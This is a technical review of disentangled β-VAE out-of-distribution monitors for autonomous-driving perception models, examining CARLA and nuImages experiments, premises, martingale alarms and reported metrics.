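The definition fails here because it applies to only one factor at a time. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) distinguishes the two situations. In an unseen data shift, some values of an attribute are missing from training. In a spurious correlation, attributes are correlated in training but not in the test data. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of a training set containing only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. A blue square is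 then a new combination, although the training set contains both blue objects and squares.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) measures such novelty as the share of value combinations in the test data that never occur in training. In the city example, that share is 0 for single values and 1 for pairs.

One of Ramakrishna and colleagues' test scenes starts with 50% rain and 40% brightness, and both rise out of the training range after two seconds. The researchers treat the first two seconds as in-distribution, although no training scene combined rain and brightness at levels close to these. Training scenes with 40% or 50% rain had at most 10% brightness, and those with 25% or 40% brightness had at most 5% rain.

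One possible fix is to check whether each factor's value normally occurs with the values of the other factors. If the training data contains no examples of rain in city B, this check holds both the rain and the city responsible. That is reasonable if the combination is the source of the novelty, but it doesn't determine whether the car should respond to the rain or to the city.

Treating every new combination of factor values as a cause would also be too broad. Ten factors with five values each have 50 single values, 1,125 pairs and 15,000 triples, so most real images probably contain some combination missing from the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about images in general, that only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution.

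A disentangled code does not solve this problem. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) studied image generators that received two factors as separate inputs. The generators still failed on combinations missing from training, because their later layers mixed the inputs again, and they assembled images from patches of the training data. A perception model might fail on new combinations in a similar way.

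The city example also rules out the training method of Rahiminasab and colleagues, which needs groups of images that differ in only one factor. Going from rainy city A to sunny city B changes both the weather and the city.

### Unlisted factors, missing objects and several causes

A monitor judges a particular factor using one or more latent dimensions that respond to it, which Ramakrishna and colleagues call the factor's reasoner. Their monitor had one reasoner for rain and another for brightness, plus an overall detector that used five dimensions. Only the overall detector raised an alarm on a road segment that was absent from training but had rain and brightness in range. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues had obtained the same pattern with an earlier version in *Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based Networks*, and concluded that a factor other than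 rain or brightness was responsible.

That conclusion is correct under the definition, since the simulator recorded the road segment even though the monitor had no reasoner for it. But the definition doesn't apply to a factor that nobody has recorded, such as dirt on the lens, because the image has no label for it. Concluding "something else" also assumes that the rain and brightness reasoners would have responded if those factors had been out of range. Dirt might look enough like rain to trigger the rain reasoner. Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025), in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, consider total disentanglement impossible in practice because some factors are unknown.

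The absence of something can also make an image OOD. Ramakrishna and colleagues trained a second monitor on street photographs with at least one pedestrian, so a street with none was out of range. Dry weather was OOD for the 2022 monitor of Rahiminasab and colleagues because the training images contained only low and moderate rain. The definition covers both cases because zero is a value like any other. However, a dry road may be easier for a steering network trained in the rain, so these alarms do not necessarily indicate danger.

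The absence of a familiar feature is harder to capture in a latent code than in the definition. Pedestrian density varied in training, so a latent dimension could learn to follow it. But if every training image contains lane markings, training does not reward a VAE for encoding their presence, and its latent dimensions may not change when the markings disappear. The same applies to any constant factor. In all of Ramakrishna and colleagues' CARLA scenes, the sun was at 90° in both training and testing. Under the definition, the sun angle would be responsible for an OOD image at sunset, but their monitor was not trained on any variation in sun angle from which it could learn that factor.

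When two factors are out of range, both are responsible, as in the test scene with 75% rain and 60% brightness, where both reasoners raised alarms. The definition doesn't include degrees of responsibility, so rain at 51% is as responsible as brightness at 100%. One could rank the factors by their distance from the training range, but the more unusual factor may have less effect on the steering.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) instead ranks simultaneous shifts by their effect on performance. It gives each shift a Shapley value, which is the performance loss from adding that shift, averaged over every order in which the shifts could be added. Suppose the steering error rises by 4° with rain alone, by 2° with a change in brightness alone and by 12° with both. Rain adds 4° if it comes first and 10° if it comes second, so its share is 7°. The change in brightness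 gets the remaining 5°. These shares explain the failure rather than why an input is OOD. The method also compares whole datasets, so it does not directly explain a single image.

### An OOD image need not cause a failure

Rain can make an image OOD without making the steering fail, and it can make the steering fail without making the image OOD.

Guérin and colleagues tested a classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs at several levels of brightness. It classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, and 55.2% after they tripled the brightness, the level they used for OOD test sets. More than half of the brightened images were therefore OOD because of their brightness, but the classifier did not fail on them.

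*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch with a model that locates runways during landing. In the heaviest simulated fog, the OOD monitor rejected about 95% of the images, although the model was right on about 71%.

The opposite case is a failure caused by rain that is within the training range. Rain at 45% might hide a lane marking and send the car off course, even though the training scenes included rain up to 50%. Rain then explains the failure, but the rain isn't OOD. Failures on in-distribution inputs are common in other tasks too. Guérin and colleagues' classifier misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. In Dario and colleagues' test, the runway model failed on 20.2% of uncorrupted images. About 63% of the images it failed on passed both a check on the aircraft's position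 and attitude and one on basic image properties, though some may have been unusual in ways that neither check measured.

A system's performance can drop even when it receives no new kinds of input. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a drop in performance into three parts: more examples of a hard but familiar kind, a changed relationship between inputs and correct answers, and poor performance on rare or unseen examples. A month with unusually many 45% rainstorms would belong to the first part. A monitor that checks only for out-of-range factors would miss it.

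Even a perfect OOD detector would therefore miss some of a model's errors and raise some false alarms. Accuracy figures from Guérin and colleagues imply that, on equal numbers of original and brightened images, it would catch about 88% of the classifier's errors, and about 55% of its alarms would be for images the classifier got right. They argue that monitors should be judged by whether they detect a specific model's errors. Two steering networks trained on the same scenes can fail for different reasons, even though the same factors are OOD for both.

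### The argument in five premises

The case for using disentangled features to explain a failure by factor f depends on five premises:

1. Some latent dimension encodes f.
2. Other factors do not move that dimension.
3. The dimension leaves its usual values when f leaves its training range.
4. A threshold set on training data recognises this.
5. The fact that f is out of range explains the perception model's failure.

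Premises 1, 3 and 4 ensure that an out-of-range f triggers an alarm, so the absence of an alarm is evidence that f is normal. Premise 2 ensures that an alarm is due to f and not something else. The first four premises support the claim that the image is OOD because of f, but none of them concerns the perception model.

Premise 1 is false if the VAE can reconstruct its training images well enough without f. This can happen when f barely affects the pixels, when β is too high, or when f never varies in training. Researchers can test the premise by changing f alone, within the training range, and checking whether any latent dimension responds consistently.

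**Premise 2** is the consistency condition of Shu and colleagues, extended to unusual values of the other factors. It is false if, for example, making a dry scene very bright changes the value of the rain dimension. The test is to hold the rain fixed and vary everything else, including to values outside the training range.

The training rules in Rahiminasab and colleagues' 2022 method show why unlisted factors threaten this premise. One rule makes the rain dimension respond to rain, and another, called isolation, stops rain from affecting the other dimensions. This protects the other reasoners from rain, but the rain reasoner depends on the isolation rules for the other factors. An unlisted factor has no such rule to stop it from affecting the rain dimension. In their 2025 paper, Rahiminasab and colleagues assume they can start from an encoder that has both properties for the listed factors.

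**Premise 3** concerns values outside the training range, where the scores and guarantees described earlier do not apply. The rain dimension might stop rising at 50%, or fall back towards its ordinary values. Checking this requires images with known, out-of-range amounts of rain, which a simulator can produce.

**Premise 4** can fail even when the code has clearly changed. Ramakrishna and colleagues' reasoners score each image by the KL divergence between its latent distribution and a standard normal, then compare the score with those of ordinary images. Suppose a dimension has σ = 0.5 and a mean of −1.5 for images from city A and 1.5 for images from city B. The KL is about 1.44 for both cities. If images from a new city C have a mean of 0, their codes are unlike those of any training image, but their KL is only 0.32, so they trigger no alarm. A score based on distance from the two training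 clusters would avoid this failure.

False alarms also accumulate across factors. If 38 independent reasoners each raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary images, about 32% of ordinary images will trigger at least one alarm. A proper test fixes all the thresholds on training data before counting alarms on new images. Ramakrishna and colleagues' earlier monitor does not fully meet this standard, because they chose its thresholds using test scenes that included OOD ones.

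Premise 5 is false if the perception model handles the unusual factor well or if something else caused the error. For that earlier monitor, the researchers built reasoners for rain and illumination because both affected the steering network's predictions. Both factors are therefore plausible causes in general, but this does not show that either one caused a given error. The direct test is to return only the rain to an ordinary level and see whether the steering recovers.

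### Predicting the factors directly

A simpler monitor would use a network trained to predict the rain from the image, and raise an alarm when the prediction is outside the training range. Training optimises premise 1 directly, because the network's output has to match the rain, but the other premises may still fail. The network might use darkness as a cue for rain, which violates premise 2, or never predict more than 50%, the maximum in its training data, which violates premise 3. A classifier trained only to distinguish low from moderate rain has no output for heavy rain, so the monitor would have to rely on the classifier's confidence. Premise 5 is equally uncertain for both approaches.

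Existing disentangled monitors need much of the same information as direct prediction, which is usually criticized for needing labels. Ramakrishna and colleagues used known rain and brightness values to choose their β-VAE and to match its dimensions to the factors. Rahiminasab and colleagues sorted their training images into four groups by rain level and city, and these groups already provide the labels for a rain classifier and a city classifier. Their 2025 paper treats the groups as implicit labels in its theoretical analysis. Match pairing has an advantage only when someone knows that two images have the same value for a factor but doesn't know what that value is.

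Ramakrishna and colleagues estimate that monitoring the 38 labels of the nuScenes driving dataset would take 136.8 GB of memory with a separate VAE for each label, but 10.96 GB with a single β-VAE. A single predictor with 38 outputs would also avoid most of the duplication between separate models, which makes the memory saving less of a reason to choose a β-VAE.

Neither group compared its monitor with a direct predictor. Ramakrishna and colleagues compared theirs with one-class classifiers, which learn what the training images look like and react to anything unusual. On the new road segment, these classifiers wrongly raised alarms for rain and brightness. A network trained to estimate the rain might not make that mistake, so the result doesn't show that disentanglement is better than prediction.

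Some factors can be checked without a learned model. Dario and colleagues compared the aircraft's position and attitude, which they assumed onboard sensors would supply, against fixed limits. For example, a roll of more than 10° in either direction was out of range. They also measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image and flagged values that were extreme for the training set. These checks are easy to interpret, but position sensors cannot detect fog, and an image check might report too few edges without identifying fog as the reason.

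*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) trains a separate predictor for each factor on either disentangled or entangled codes and measures the errors on data from outside the training distribution. Adding predictors trained directly on the pixels, with the same labels, would make the comparison fair and show whether disentanglement helps to identify unusual factors.

Even if direct predictors did as well, a VAE would have other advantages. It can learn from unlabelled images, and its remaining dimensions may reveal a change in a factor nobody listed, as they did on the new road. Unlike a rain predictor, it also has a decoder, which could in principle redraw the same scene with less rain to test whether the steering recovers.

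## Matching latent dimensions to factors after training a β-VAE

The β-VAE objective does not determine which latent dimension will vary with the rain, or whether any will. One option is to train the network first, then use images with known factor values to search for that dimension. Ramakrishna and colleagues built their monitor this way, and the labels did not affect the weights of any one network.

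### One network per factor

Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues tried a simpler version in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE* (2020), using nuScenes, a dataset of real driving scenes. They trained a separate β-VAE for each factor, on images that shared one value of that factor. For time of day, they used 1,000 daytime images with mixed weather and traffic. They then compared each latent dimension's average KL on these images with its average on a validation set that also included night images. They used the dimension with the largest difference as the detector, which raised an alarm when its KL exceeded a fixed threshold.

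| Factor | KL threshold | Training images below it | Alarms on ordinary test images | Alarms on OOD test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 4.0 | 75% | 1% | 95% |
| Traffic | 1.45 | 70% | 10% | 74% |
| Pedestrians | 0.06 | 92% | 0% | 100% |

The false alarm rates look too low. A quarter of the daytime training images were above the threshold for time of day, but only 1% of the daytime test images were. The test images were probably less varied than the training images, so the false alarm rate on other daytime scenes could be much higher.

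The perfect score for pedestrians is the least convincing of the three results. The traffic and pedestrian detectors used the same images, in which the ordinary streets were quiet and empty and the OOD streets were busy and had pedestrians. Because traffic and pedestrians changed together, the test could not show which of them a dimension followed. The training images contained no pedestrians, and none of the networks could reconstruct pedestrians. A threshold of 0.06 also means the chosen dimension stayed close to the prior on nearly all training images, so it carried almost no information about them. It may have responded to any difference between quiet and busy streets.

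### Choosing β and the size of the code

The 2021 method trains a single β-VAE for all factors, using several values of each. It first divides the labelled images into partitions, each with one factor that varies more than the others. In CARLA, the rain partition had three scenes, with 5%, 40% and 50% rain. The brightness partition had three more, with 9%, 25% and 40% brightness. These six scenes and two dry, dark ones provided 6,000 images. Ramakrishna and colleagues used 4,000 for training and 2,000 for calibrating the alarms.

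They chose β and the number of latent dimensions, n, by searching for the values that gave the highest mutual information gap (MIG). Each trial meant training a new network and computing its MIG on the partitions, so they used Bayesian optimisation to reduce the number of trials. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the MIG, with an uncertainty, for each untried setting. The next trial uses the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far.

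The search took 14 hours and selected β = 1.4 and n = 30, with a MIG of 0.0018. A grid search over 360 settings took more than a week and selected the same values. Random search took 20 hours and reached a MIG of only 0.00032, at β = 1.5 and n = 40. The search range for n was 30 to 200, so the selected code was the smallest allowed, and a smaller one might have scored higher.

### Ranking the dimensions

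To match dimensions to factors, Ramakrishna and colleagues apply the following steps to each partition:

1. Compute the KL of every latent dimension for every image in a scene.
2. For each dimension, average the absolute change in KL from one image to the next over the whole scene.
3. Compute the variance of these averages across the scenes in the partition.
4. Keep the dimensions with the highest variance, and use the top one as the factor's reasoner.

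They kept four dimensions per partition, a number they chose by judgement. The overall detector uses every dimension that appears on either list, which made five in CARLA. These were the rankings, with the variances in brackets:

| Rank | Rain partition | Brightness partition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dimension 2 (0.09) | Dimension 25 (0.16) |
| 2 | Dimension 25 (0.06) | Dimension 0 (0.09) |
| 3 | Dimension 0 (0.05) | Dimension 20 (0.07) |
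| 4 | Dimension 29 (0.02) | Dimension 2 (0.07) |

Dimension 2 became the rain reasoner and dimension 25 the brightness reasoner.

The ranking can miss a dimension that tracks rain. Each training scene had a constant amount of rain, so the changes in step 2 come from whatever else differs between consecutive images. Suppose a dimension has a KL of 0.2 throughout the scene with light rain, and 1.0 and 1.8 throughout the other two. It separates the three rain levels perfectly, but its KL never changes within a scene, so its variance in step 3 is zero and it ranks last. Another dimension might have the same average KL in all three scenes, but change by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 between consecutive images in the respective scenes. Its variance is 0.16, which would put it first.

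The procedure therefore favours dimensions whose values fluctuate more from frame to frame in some scenes than in others. Heavy rain could well cause this, since the streaks move between frames. But the three rain scenes also differed in road segment and slightly in brightness, and with only three scenes these differences could determine the ranking.

### From a code to an alarm

At run time, the monitor computes a score for each image, converts it to a p-value, combines the last 20 p-values into one number, and adds up that number over time. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) had already combined p-values this way, but used a VAE's reconstruction accuracy as the score. Ramakrishna and colleagues used the average KL divergence of the selected dimensions, with one dimension for each reasoner and five for the overall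 detector.

**The p-value** is the share of calibration images whose score is at least as high as the new image's. Suppose there are ten calibration images, and their scores on the rain reasoner are

0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.6

A new image has μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 in that dimension, which gives a KL of 2.32. Only one of the ten calibration scores is that high, so p = 0.1. If the new image had μ = 3, its KL would be 4.82, and p would be 0.

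A p-value of 0 makes the next step's result infinite. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard formula, which avoids this by adding 1 to both the count and the number of calibration images. The two p-values are then 2/11 and 1/11. With 2,000 calibration images, the smallest possible value is about 0.0005.

**The martingale** combines the p-values of the last 20 images:

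M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012) explain such formulas as a betting game in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*. A player starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each p-value as it arrives. With this formula, the player profits only if many p-values are small. If the images are ordinary, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the expected capital stays at 1 and the chance of it ever reaching C is at most 1/C.

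**The cumulative sum** S starts at zero and changes with every image:

S ← max(0, S + log M − ω)

The constant ω stops the sum from growing on ordinary images, and an alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ. The overall detector has ω = 14 and τ = 100, and the reasoners have ω = 18 and τ = 130. The table, which uses natural logarithms, shows what happens when all 20 p-values in the window are equal.

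| Every p-value | log M | Change in the detector's sum per image | Change in a reasoner's sum per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −2.9 | −16.9 | −20.9 |
| 0.5 | −2.1 | −16.1 | −20.1 |
| 0.05 | 16.3 | +2.3 | −1.7 |
| 0.01 | 39.5 | +25.5 | +21.5 |

If the p-value stays at 0.01, the detector raises an alarm after four steps and a reasoner after seven. If it stays at 0.05, the detector takes 44 steps, and a reasoner never raises an alarm because its sum cannot rise above zero. The detector's sum grows only if the steady p-value is below about 0.06, and a reasoner's only if it is below about 0.044. A factor that is only slightly out of range could therefore trigger the detector but no reasoner, and this result looks the same as one from an unlisted cause.

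The 1/C bound doesn't hold for the finished monitor, because consecutive camera images are far from independent. The simulated car moved at 0.5 metres per second and took 13 images per second, so it advanced about 4 cm between images. If one image of ordinary road gives a p-value of 0.03, the next 19 will probably give similar values. The martingale then counts almost the same evidence 20 times and log M reaches 23, enough for a false alarm in less than a second. Ramakrishna and colleagues recognise that a time series breaks the usual assumptions. They use a short window because they consider the images within it interchangeable, but a short window doesn't make the images independent evidence.

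All the p-values also depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence can inflate the error rate of Fisher's test, another way of combining p-values. With three times as many test images as calibration images, a nominal 5% error rate becomes 20.5%. With 20 test images and 2,000 calibration images, their formula gives about 5.1%, so the similarity between neighbouring images is the larger problem here.

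### The CARLA tests

Ramakrishna and colleagues tested the monitor on five simulated 20-second drives. In the drives with unusual weather or light, the conditions changed suddenly after two seconds.

| Test scene | Change | Overall detector | Rain reasoner | Brightness reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | – | – | – |
| Rain | Rain from 40% to 60% | Alarm | Alarm | – |
| Brightness | Brightness from 25% to 60% | Alarm | – | Alarm |
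| Both | Rain from 50% to 75%, brightness from 40% to 60% | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| New road | Unfamiliar road segment | Alarm | – | – |

Each reasoner was correct in every scene. This is the best evidence for the method, because a monitor that only measured how unusual a scene was overall could not have distinguished the rain scene from the brightness scene. However, the evidence covers only one size of change per factor and one new road. Ramakrishna and colleagues report no separate error rate for the reasoners.

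The tests also don't show that identifying the factor helped the car. When the overall detector raised an alarm, control passed to the simulator's autopilot, whichever factor was responsible. The autopilot drives using information built into the simulator, so rain and glare don't affect it.

Ramakrishna and colleagues report an F1 score of 96.98% for the overall detector on the ordinary, combined and new-road scenes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is normally the share of alarms that are correct, TP/(TP + FP), and recall is the share of OOD images that trigger an alarm, TP/(TP + FN). TP counts correct alarms, FP false alarms and FN missed OOD images. The paper swaps the formulas for precision and recall, as does the 2022 journal version.

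The mistake affects the "minimum sensitivity" of 96%, which is meant to be the lower of the recalls for the rain and brightness scenes. If the calculation followed the printed formula, the 96% is a precision and doesn't measure how many OOD images the detector missed. F1 is unaffected because it treats precision and recall symmetrically.

The precision of 46% on the new road is harder to interpret. Ramakrishna and colleagues describe it as the monitor's precision in recognising that neither rain nor brightness was the cause. But the paper defines errors in this scene by whether the monitor flagged the image, without mentioning the reasoners. If the detector alone had scored 46% on the new road, by either formula, its pooled F1 could not have exceeded about 84%, even with perfect results on the other scenes. The figure therefore probably counts the reasoners' output as well. If so, the monitor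 did far better than pairs of one-class classifiers, one for each factor, which scored about 1%, but it still gave the wrong result about half the time. The single clean row in the table does not show this error rate.

The detector took 74.09 milliseconds per image, just under the 77 milliseconds between images. Using all the latent dimensions took about 400 milliseconds. In Ramakrishna and colleagues' preliminary version from 2020, the time was also 74.09 milliseconds with nine dimensions, but only 88 with all 30, so the time saved by using fewer dimensions seems to depend heavily on the implementation. The pairs of one-class classifiers were faster, at 43 to 57 milliseconds, but needed more than twice the memory.

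### How much did disentanglement contribute?

The best network's MIG was 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the three rain levels in a partition are equally common, their entropy is 1.58 bits, so the most informative dimension carried only about 0.003 bits more information than the next. By this measure, the code was almost completely entangled. The preliminary version had the same β and n but a MIG of 0.000072, 25 times lower. Its reasoners still responded correctly to heavier rain, to a change in both factors and to a new road.

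The rankings suggest that dimensions mix factors, which a low MIG alone doesn't prove, because storing each factor in two dimensions also lowers it. Dimension 25, the brightness reasoner, ranked second for rain. Dimension 2, the rain reasoner, varied nearly as much in the brightness partition (variance 0.07) as in the rain partition (0.09). Applying Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement formula to these variances gives about 0.01 for dimension 2 and 0.15 for dimension 25, where 1 would mean that a dimension responds to a single factor. These scores are rough, because the variances measure how much a dimension fluctuates, not how much information it carries about a factor.

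One of the paper's explanations also conflicts with the KL formula. Ramakrishna and colleagues describe the latent dimensions clustered near μ = 0 and log σ² = 0 in a plot as the informative ones, but a dimension with those values matches the prior and carries no information. In their preliminary paper, they correctly describe uninformative dimensions as having a KL close to zero. The ranking procedure doesn't use the plot, so the mistake doesn't change which dimensions they selected.

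The comparison between networks is more useful for judging the role of β. Ramakrishna and colleagues also chose networks by training loss instead of MIG. This favours β = 1, an ordinary VAE, because a higher β increases the penalty for any given network.

| Network | Chosen by | Dimensions used | F1 | Minimum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1.4, n = 30 | MIG, Bayesian optimisation | 5 | 96.98% | 96% |
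| β = 1.5, n = 40 | MIG, random search | 5 | 80.75% | 35% |
| β = 1.2, n = 30 | Training loss, random search | 5 | 94.9% | 71% |
| β = 1, n = 30 | Training loss, Bayesian optimisation | 5 | 95.83% | 63% |
| β = 1, n = 30 | Training loss, Bayesian optimisation | 30 | 85.89% | 73% |
| β = 1, n = 40 | Training loss, grid search | 5 | 84.65% | 54% |

An ordinary VAE with five selected dimensions came within about one percentage point of the best F1, so the higher β does little to improve overall OOD detection. Selecting the dimensions mattered more, since using all 30 lowered the same VAE's F1 by ten points.

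Minimum sensitivity gives stronger evidence that raising β helps. With 30 dimensions, it rose from 63% at β = 1 to 71% at β = 1.2 and 96% at β = 1.4. But the network with β = 1.5 had the lowest value, 35%, perhaps because it had 40 dimensions. Each row describes one network, and Locatello and colleagues found that the random seed alone can cause large differences. Separating the effect of β from chance would require several seeds per setting.

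Ramakrishna and colleagues didn't report whether the ordinary VAE's best dimensions could also distinguish rain from brightness, so their results don't settle how much disentanglement contributed. If those dimensions could, the method's success would come mainly from the labelled partitions and the ranking. Rahiminasab and colleagues later retested the method against their own, which assigns factors to dimensions during training.

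The researchers also set ω, τ and the window length by hand, after looking at false alarms in trial runs. They used the same values as in the 2020 version, even though the network and the selected dimensions had changed. The results might therefore be less sensitive to the settings than expected, but a person would still need to check the settings for a new camera or dataset.

### The test on street photographs

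The second test used nuImages, a set of real driving photographs taken twice per second. The four training scenes had medium or high levels of both traffic and pedestrians. The search selected β = 1.1 and n = 30, with a MIG of 0.0006, a third of the CARLA value. Four dimensions served as the overall detector, and two of them also served as the reasoners for traffic and pedestrians.

In an ordinary scene of 30 images, the detector and the pedestrian reasoner raised no alarms, and the traffic reasoner raised two false ones. In the OOD scene of 70 images, either traffic or pedestrians were missing. The detector flagged all but the first five images, and the pedestrian reasoner flagged all but the first nine. At two images per second, nine images is a delay of about 4.5 seconds, during which a car travelling at 30 km/h would cover 37 metres.

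The traffic reasoner raised no alarm in the OOD scene, but it is unclear whether this was correct. The paper first describes traffic in most of these images as within the training range, and later as mostly zero. Zero traffic was outside that range, so if the second description is right, the reasoner should have raised an alarm.

Ramakrishna and colleagues call these results preliminary. They had trouble finding continuous sequences in which only one factor changed, and both the partitions and the ranking depend on such sequences. They also had to convert coarse labels into levels using manually set thresholds. Sundar and colleagues had earlier run into a related problem on nuScenes. In scenes with very varied backgrounds, every latent dimension encoded the background, and increasing the code to 100 dimensions didn't help.

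### Unfamiliar images with low scores

The monitor works only if unusual images have a high KL. *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021), which describes a similar monitor for a small robot, states this assumption as a fact about the encoder. But the training objective doesn't make the KL high on unfamiliar images, and some may have codes close to the prior, as in the earlier example of city C. Their p-values are then close to 1. Even 20 such images in a row only lower log M towards its minimum of −3.04, so the monitor treats them as very normal.

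This could happen in CARLA with moderate rain. The training scenes had 0%, 5%, 40% or 50% rain, averaging about 12%. Suppose the rain dimension rises steadily with the rain and averages zero over the training set, as the prior encourages. A scene with 20% rain would then have a code closer to zero than a dry scene's, and probably a lower KL, although no training image had 20% rain. The KL also ignores the sign of μ, so if all the training codes were near 1.5, an image at −1.5 would go undetected.

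Alessi, Ansuini and Rodríguez (2025), in *Density-Informed VAE (DiVAE)*, trained a standard VAE on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The average log-density of the codes under the prior was 0.504 higher for clothing than for digits, so clothing looked slightly more normal by that measure. The average KL was still 3.165 higher for clothing because the encoder's distributions were also narrower, so a KL score would have correctly rated clothing as more unusual on average. However, this KL covers the whole code, and a reasoner usually reads only one dimension.

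A different martingale could help detect codes that are unusually close to the prior. Fedorova and colleagues proposed a plug-in version that estimates the distribution of past p-values and bets on any departure from uniformity, including a cluster near 1. But consecutive camera images have similar p-values even on an ordinary road. The plug-in version would bet on those clusters too, so it might reduce missed alarms but cause false ones.

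## Assigning factors to latent dimensions during training

Training a β-VAE first and then searching for a rain dimension works only if the network happens to learn one. Rahiminasab and colleagues (2022) instead reserved a dimension for rain before training and added terms to the objective that tie it to the rain. They tested their approach against other methods, including Ramakrishna and colleagues' β-VAE monitor, which two of the 2022 paper's three authors had also worked on.

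Reserving dimensions also makes a monitor easier to maintain. The latent dimensions of a VAE can swap roles between training runs, so an engineer who retrains the network has to find the rain dimension again. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) uses a matching algorithm to line up the dimensions of different runs. This matching is unnecessary if dimension 3 always represents rain.

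### Four groups of images

The method requires training images sorted into groups by their factor values. Rahiminasab and colleagues varied two factors in CARLA, rain and city. Their training images came from city 3, which has rural roads, and city 4, which has highways, each in low and in moderate rain. Each of the four combinations had 750 training images and 150 calibration images. The paper gives the rain intensities without a unit, so one can't compare them with the percentages in Ramakrishna and colleagues' tests.

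The groups provide the match pairing. Two images from the same city in different rain conditions form a rain pair, and two images from different cities in the same rain conditions form a city pair. The researchers reserved dimension 3 of the 30-dimensional latent code for rain and dimension 6 for the city.

### Adaptation and isolation

The objective contains two rules for each factor. For rain they are:

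- **Adaptation:** when the rain changes, dimension 3 must change.
- **Isolation:** when the rain changes, the other 29 dimensions must not.

Both rules measure change as the KL divergence between the codes of the two images in a pair, rescaled within each batch to between 0 and 1.

Rahiminasab and colleagues don't expect a network to satisfy these rules completely, so they write them in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. "Not a" has the truth value 1 − a, and "a and b" has the truth value a × b. A logic tensor network is a neural network whose training loss is built from such statements. Here the statements describe violations of the rules, and training minimizes their truth values.

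Let d be the change in dimension 3 for one rain pair, and e the change in the other dimensions. Over a batch of pairs from one city, the formulas give

adaptation loss = √(average of (1 − d)²)

isolation loss = 1 − √(average of (1 − e)²)

Suppose three pairs have d = 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and e = 0.05, 0.1 and 0. The adaptation loss is 0.37 and the isolation loss is 0.05. Most of the remaining loss comes from the third pair, where dimension 3 barely responded to the change in rain.

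For each rule on the rain factor, the method multiplies the losses from the two cities. For the city factor, it multiplies the losses from the two rain levels instead. The total loss is the average of six terms: the reconstruction error, the KL penalty, and four rule losses, two for each factor.

These formulas are weaker than the rules in words. Because of the multiplication, the adaptation loss for rain is zero if dimension 3 follows the rain perfectly in city 3, even if it doesn't respond to the rain in city 4. The isolation loss is also lower for rare, large leaks than for frequent, small ones with the same average. Three pairs with e = 0.3 give a loss of 0.3, but pairs with e = 0.9, 0 and 0 give only 0.18. Rare, large leaks are the most likely to make a monitor identify the wrong factor. Training may well reduce all of these errors together in practice, but the objective doesn't guarantee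 this.

The images in a pair can also differ in ways that the groups don't record. Two images from city 3 in different rain may also show different traffic or different stretches of road, and the adaptation rule rewards dimension 3 for responding to any of these differences. Following the rain lowers the loss most reliably because every rain pair differs in rain, but traffic can still influence the dimension. The isolation rule also penalises the other dimensions for encoding traffic or road position, even though the decoder needs this information for a good reconstruction.

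### A mixture for each reasoner

After training, the researchers use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to find the cluster centres of the calibration codes in dimension 3. There are two clusters because the images contain two levels of rain. The researchers use these centres to build a Gaussian mixture, a sum of two bell curves that approximates the distribution of ordinary codes. If a new image has a low probability under the mixture, the rain reasoner raises an alarm. The city reasoner does the same with dimension 6.

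A mixture can detect images like those from city C in the earlier example, which had a low KL even though their codes lay midway between two training clusters centred at −1.5 and 1.5. If the codes in each cluster have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mixture's density is about 45 times lower at the midpoint than at either centre.

The mixture still needs an alarm threshold. Rahiminasab and colleagues report only AUROCs, so their results don't show how many false alarms a threshold chosen on the calibration images would cause.

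### Which images count as unusual rain?

Unlike the training images, the test images also included dry weather, heavy rain (0.008–0.009, compared with at most 0.006 in training) and a third city, city 5, which has urban roads.

| Type of image | Training images | Test of the rain reasoner | Test of the city reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar city, familiar rain | 3,000 | 1,296 | 324 |
| Familiar city, dry or heavy rain | 0 | 648 | 324 |
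| New city, familiar rain | 0 | 324 | 324 |
| New city, dry or heavy rain | 0 | 324 | 324 |

The rain reasoner had an AUROC of 0.98 and the city reasoner 0.89. Half of the images in the city test come from the new city, and both halves contain the same mix of rain levels, so a dimension that responded only to rain would score 0.5.

The rain test is harder to interpret. According to the paper, each test set contained equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images. For the rain test, that is true only if the 324 images from the new city whose rain is within the training range count as OOD. But a correct rain reasoner should not flag those images as unusual.

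If images of familiar rain in the new city did count as OOD, an AUROC of 0.98 would mean that the rain reasoner was flagging rain when only the city had changed. These images would make up a quarter of the OOD half, and a perfect rain reasoner could only rank them at chance, for an AUROC of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.88. To reach 0.98, the reasoner would have to rank them above ordinary images at least 92% of the time.

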